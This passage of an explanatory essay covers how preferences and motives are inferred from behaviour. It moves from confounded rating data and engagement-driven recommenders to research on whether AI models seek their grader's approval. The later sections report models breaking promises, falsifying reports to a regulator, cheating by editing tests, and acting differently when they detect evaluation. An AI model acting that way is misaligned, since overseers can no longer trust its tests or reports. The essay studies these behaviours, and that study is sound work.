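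To measure the damage, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public collection of ratings in two parts. In one part, people asked for help and rated how helpful the answers were. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and rated how harmless the replies were. A rater's goal therefore always matched the type of question. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial ratings for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of replies to a provocation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these to build training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which goal and question matched in 50% to 100% of cases.

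They compared three models. The simple one received the rater's goal as an extra input. The second formed one description of each answer and scored it separately for each goal. The adversarial model did the same, but training also penalized it if the rater's goal could be guessed from the description. The table shows how often each model predicted the preferred answer, where random guessing would give 50%.

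| Training cases where goal and question matched | Simple model, mismatched cases | Separate scores, mismatched cases | Adversarial model, mismatched cases | Adversarial model, matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

As the confounding grew, the adversarial model got better at the matched cases and worse at the mismatched ones. A developer who tested it only on more data of the same kind would have seen an improvement. The better designs helped when the training data contained some mismatched cases, but without any, no design did much better than guessing. The experiment was also easier than real life because the models were given each rater's goal, whereas a company seldom knows why a user prefers an answer.

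### Qualities that go together

Overlap can't hold literally for text, since almost every possible answer is missing from the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited number of underlying features, such as truthfulness and length, determine what people prefer. The data then need to cover every combination of these features, but not every answer.

Good features tend to occur together, though. In UltraFeedback, a widely used set of rated answers, truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63. To test the effect of this correlation, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined a reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then used the reward to pick the better answer in each comparison and trained models on the results, without giving them either feature's score.

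When the two features were uncorrelated in training, the models correctly predicted 69.3% of similar new comparisons and 64.5% of comparisons in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. When the correlation was 0.9, accuracy was still 67.6% on similar comparisons but fell to 57.8% on those in which the features conflicted.

Only comparisons in which the features conflict show how much each one matters. If the differences between answers follow a bell curve and the features have correlation ρ, the share of such conflicts is

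1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

This is 50% with no correlation, 30% at a correlation of 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. Collecting more ratings would eventually supply enough conflicts, but it is a slow way to get them.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar would rather plan how the data is collected. Ideally, researchers would assign questions and answers at random to a representative group of raters. They would also write pairs of answers that differ in a single feature, concentrate on the comparisons where the model's predictions are least certain, and ask raters for their reasons. The same approach exposed habit and ignorance in the canteen. The advice is good but may be hard to follow, because it is difficult to shorten an answer without leaving anything out, and a layperson judging answers to a cardiologist's question may have no settled preference.

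### One more chip

Planned comparisons still record what people pick in the moment, which may not be what they would want on reflection. Recommendation systems have this problem on a large scale, because they learn mostly from clicks and viewing time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare them to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, although the guest may hope somebody takes it away.

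In their model, a user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average to the user's reflective side until that side has had enough, and looking at it costs W, the value of doing something else. After each item, the reflective side remains interested with probability q. But with probability p, an item also triggers an impulse to see the next one, whatever the reflective side wants. The average session length T and the user's average net benefit S are

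T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user stays away. Let v be 2 and W be 1, and compare two ways to make sessions longer:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 3 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

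The two middle rows both have sessions of seven items, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell which change it has made. A randomized test wouldn't help, because it would correctly show that each change increased viewing by two items. If the platform keeps making its content harder to put down, viewing rises until the benefit reaches zero, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform aims only to make its users happy, so the harm comes from its belief that people watch what they value.

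They accept that compelling content may also be more enjoyable, so they don't conclude that all of it is bad. But they assume that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones, which is a normative assumption that viewing data couldn't confirm.

### What a tempted person would put on the menu

Recording which items people choose, as well as how long they stay, doesn't solve the problem. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, proves this with a model of temptation by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Each item x has a value c(x) on reflection and a temptation t(x). At the table, a person takes the item with the highest c + t. Beforehand, when she can still choose which menu A she will face, a menu is worth

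U(A) = max[c(x) + t(x)] − max t(x)

where each maximum is over the items on the menu. The last term is the cost of having temptation in front of her.

| | Tempted diner | Diner who likes steak |
|---|---|---|
| Lentils: value on reflection, temptation | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Steak: value on reflection, temptation | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |
| Choice when the canteen serves both | Steak | Steak |
| Value of a canteen that serves both | 0 | 3 |
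| Value of a canteen that serves only lentils | 2 | 2 |

The two women order the same lunch from any menu, but one would be glad if the canteen stopped serving steak. Moving any amount from c to t doesn't change what a person orders, so records of what she eats are always consistent with opposite rankings of what she wants on reflection. Someone who resists a temptation may also want it gone. If steak tempted the first woman by only 1 instead of 3, she would always take the lentils, but she would still prefer a canteen without steak.

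Milli's remedy is to ask people to compare menus before temptation arrives. For any two dishes, two of these comparisons are enough to learn which one a person would take and which one tempts her more. With n dishes there are about 2ⁿ menus, but the number of questions needed to rank them all grows only as n² log n. The method works for people who foresee their own weakness. A diner who wrongly expects to resist a tempting dish sees no reason to have it removed from the menu, so her answers would look like those of someone who is never tempted.

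### What Twitter users said they wanted

Clicks also depend on what people believe. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Feder, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) considers a viewer who sees that a film is "a 92% match". She may take this to mean that she would like the film, or suspect that somebody paid for the score. The paper shows that two users can leave the same records but need different models to predict their choices once the available content changes, because they have different beliefs about where recommendations come from.

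Milli and two colleagues tried to estimate how strongly each action on Twitter (now X) indicates that a user values a notification. They assumed that nobody values a notification after clicking "See less often" on it, and used this assumption to interpret the other actions. The results depended heavily on the causal diagram. In one version, clicking on a notification lowered the estimated chance that the user valued it from 50% to 32%. The researchers then noticed that people often click to find out what a notification is before rejecting it. When they added this link to the diagram, a click raised the chance to 65%, and a retweet raised it to 96%. The new figures are more plausible, but they were also judged mainly by their plausibility. The model put the chance after a reply at 93%, although people also reply because they are angry.

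For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Earlier studies had linked angry posts to high engagement, but people might have chosen to follow angry accounts. Comparing the two sets of tweets largely removes that explanation.

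The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. Users said they wanted to see the algorithm's selection only slightly more than the recent tweets (0.06), and they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ for political content, though the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time.

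Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person had asked to see. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, so people's considered requests were not noticeably fairer to their opponents than their clicks were.

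## Applying the same tests to AI models

The office worker asks the canteen's chatbot whether the lentils contain beef stock. It checks the recipe and tells her that they do. It may have answered helpfully because training made helping people one of its aims. It may have done so because it expects approval from its *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. Or it may be continuing a pattern in its training data, where most such questions came with helpful answers. In a person, the corresponding explanations would be concern, the wish to look good, and habit.

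A model is easier to study than a person in some ways. Researchers can copy it and give both copies exactly the same task hundreds of times, with no memory of earlier attempts. They can also change what one copy believes by training it further, whereas an information experiment on people has to compare two groups and hope that they accept the message. (A model's belief, here, is just an assumption that affects what it does.)

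The main difficulty is that a model may recognize a test. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, while a stray line of text mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model thinks about the grader and answers 4, apparently to win approval. The same motive can also look to an observer like caring about users. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), includes a model that sided with users against the stated grader because it reasoned that graders would reward that.

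### Changing what a model thinks its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, therefore left the grader's wishes out of the test. They changed the model's beliefs beforehand through *synthetic document finetuning*, further training on invented memos, articles and papers that all treat some claim as true. The documents described what various parties wanted but never how AI models behaved, so the model had no behavior to copy.

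Changing one belief at a time didn't work. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. The researchers then gave two parties opposite wishes. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants double quotation marks and users want single ones, and the other copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks. If G is the grader, D the other party and f a style, the measure is

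gap = rate of f (G wants f, D wants the opposite) − rate of f (G wants the opposite, D wants f)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The method changes the model's belief while holding the situation fixed, much as some dictator games varied only what the receiver would learn.

OpenAI supplied four versions of o3, saved at successive stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. None of these versions had received safety training. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, for comparison, a fictional EU regulation. The researchers retrained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three choices of coding style and two directions. They used about 9,200 documents per copy.

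Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor was larger in the latest version than in the earliest, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient to any authority in the documents. The increase in the grader's favor was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and doubtful on the other two.

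How a model uses quotation marks has no bearing on its character, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model needed an editing tool to finish a programming task, but could get access to it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise in about 300 attempts per case, and the results we would expect from different motives.

| | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
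|---|---|---|
| Seeks the grader's approval | Breaks the promise | Keeps it |
| Follows the leadership's wishes | Keeps it | Breaks the promise |
| Values honesty for its own sake | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Finishes tasks out of habit | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
| Early version of o3 | Broke it 40% of the time | Broke it 24% of the time |
| Late version of o3 | Broke it 87% of the time | Broke it 9% of the time |

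The late version comes close to the first row. Someone who saw only its behavior in the last column would have thought it fairly trustworthy. Before it read any documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% case. In a second task, the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

### What the gap can and can't reveal

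To check the method on models with known motives, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training.

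A better check used two models that the safety organization Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had already judged that Kimi's tendency to cheat was weaker.

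A large gap is therefore good evidence that a model is working for its grader. A gap of zero is much harder to interpret. A model that keeps its promise in both columns may value honesty or may keep promises out of habit. The grader's wishes and the leadership's may also influence it equally and cancel out. Or the documents may not have worked, since models that could state the new facts when asked often didn't use them on a task.

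This last problem could also distort comparisons between versions. The late version of o3 brought up the documents' claims more often while it worked, which may partly explain why it sided with the grader more often. The researchers repeated their analysis using only attempts in which the model correctly recalled the claims in its written reasoning, and the gap still grew. However, on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early version's attempts. Better recall probably explains some but not all of the rise.

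The evidence for a rise also comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. It depends on the documents having changed only the intended beliefs, which the researchers did not check broadly. They did compare their method with the easier one of stating everyone's wishes in the prompt. The easier method could detect a pull toward the grader, but the pull did not grow between the early and late versions of the model. The late version produced more speculation about the purpose of the test and was less responsive to instructions in general.

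Implanted beliefs may not always go deep enough to change behavior. Models that learn to cheat on their training tasks can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a failed attempt to prevent this by training a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as useful to developers. The training mixed in ordinary text and put a special tag before each document. Højmark and colleagues had dropped both steps because they make a new belief less likely to come to mind, so the failure may not carry over to their experiment. In a discussion of *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers doubted that fake documents would keep working on more capable models, which may notice that the new facts don't fit with what else they know.

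Even a large gap does not establish the deeper motive. A model may want approval for its own sake, or to avoid being retrained so that it can pursue something else later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that focusing on reward alone would miss similar motives that are at least as plausible.

### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Højmark and colleagues fixed a model's beliefs to find out its aim. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead assume that an observer knows an agent's aim but not all its beliefs, and ask how well the agent's past behavior can predict what it will do in new conditions.

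One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients had blood pressure in a certain range. Among them, A always worked and B worked half the time. Now the AI has to treat patients who all take a second drug that puts their blood pressure in that range.

The patients who were in that range without the drug may have differed from the rest in ways nobody recorded, such as fitness, so A may not be the right choice even though it looks like the obvious one. The AI might believe that A would help 80% of the new patients and B 20%, or that A would help 40% and B 80%. Both beliefs fit everything that happened in training, but they lead to opposite treatments.

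In a case this simple, the possible range is easy to work out. Let q be the share of past patients who were already in the range, and m the amount by which A did better than B among them. The advantage that the AI sees in A then lies between

qm − (1 − q) and qm + (1 − q)

The 1 − q is the share of other patients, for whom the drug might make A always fail and B always work, or the reverse. With q = 0.4 and m = 0.5, the range runs from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Ruling out B would require q to be above two thirds. Even if A had always worked and B never had, q would have to be above one half.

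Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range. If the observer knows that something will change but not how, past behavior rules out nothing. They also show that an observer can't tell from behavior whether an agent believes its decision is fair, in the sense that it would have served a patient equally well had the patient belonged to another group.

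These results depend on generous assumptions, and relaxing any of them makes prediction harder. One is that the agent has correct beliefs about what its acts do in training. If those beliefs can be off by up to 0.1, the lower limit in the example falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. Another is that the agent chooses whatever it expects to work best. If it ignores small differences, the observer can rule out a treatment only when the other is better by a clear margin.

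For questions of motive, the most important assumption is that the observer can measure what the agent is pursuing. Suppose the medical AI has its own standard of health, and at least 90% of the patients who are well by the official measure are also well by the AI's standard. The lower limit is then −0.64. If nothing connects the two, the limit is −1 and the record is useless. An observer who doesn't know whether a model is pursuing patients' health or its grader's approval may be close to this second case.

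### Models that can tell a test from real use

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that behavioral tests can fail to distinguish an aligned model, which has the intended aims, from one that merely complies when it detects an evaluation. The proof assumes that the tests cover a limited set of situations, that models can act on clues about whether they are being tested, and that two possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. These two models produce each possible test record with the same probability, so no method of scoring the records can tell them apart.

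The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, which establishes that a merely compliant model is possible, but not that training is likely to produce one. As an example, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to answer "REFUSE" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and "COMPLY" when told that it was in real use. It did so perfectly on new questions. When the instructions conveyed the same thing in other words, it gave the right answer only 16% of the time and usually gave neither answer. Because this behavior was trained deliberately and was rather fragile, it is weak evidence about what ordinary training produces. The late version of o3 is more worrying evidence, because nobody had set out to make its honesty depend on the grader.

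The assumption about clues can fail if tests look enough like real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a model's behavior can differ between the two settings, given how much information the clues carry. For example, if tests and real conversations are equally common and the clues let a model correctly guess which one it is in 60% of the time, the frequency of any act can differ between them by at most about 20 percentage points.

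Clues that a conversation is real can be rare but perfectly reliable. Suppose 2% of real conversations contain an unmistakable sign that they are real. A model that misbehaves only when it sees this sign will pass every test and still misbehave in one real conversation out of fifty. Evaluators can also check samples of real conversations, which relaxes the assumption that they see only tests, but a sample can still miss rare cases.

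The theorem also covers only evaluators who are limited to observing a model's inputs and outputs. An evaluator who also changes the model's beliefs about its grader could expose a compliant model that passes every ordinary test, provided the model doesn't realize that the documents used to change its beliefs are false.

### Evidence from inside the model

Armstrong and Mindermann suggested that someone who could read Alice's thinking at the poker table might see whether she was trying to win. Researchers can partly do this with AI models. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic monitored the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the task didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

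The office worker may know that colleagues are watching and still care about animals, so awareness of being watched doesn't establish a motive. In the discussion of *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader quotes Anthropic's report on two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes a causal test. Researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with grader awareness while the model worked. The model then did less of what graders seemed to encourage and earned less reward. The changes were mostly in style and presentation, and the researchers saw no serious increase in bad behavior. This suggests that grader awareness influenced how the model presented its work more than whether it behaved well.

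This kind of test needs no fake documents and gives the model no suspicious prompt to notice. But it works only if the internal activity that researchers label grader awareness really represents awareness of a grader. Anthropic's researchers found this activity with a tool that translates internal activity into text, and a second method gave broadly similar results. A third method, which tries to break the activity down into separate concepts, did not find it.
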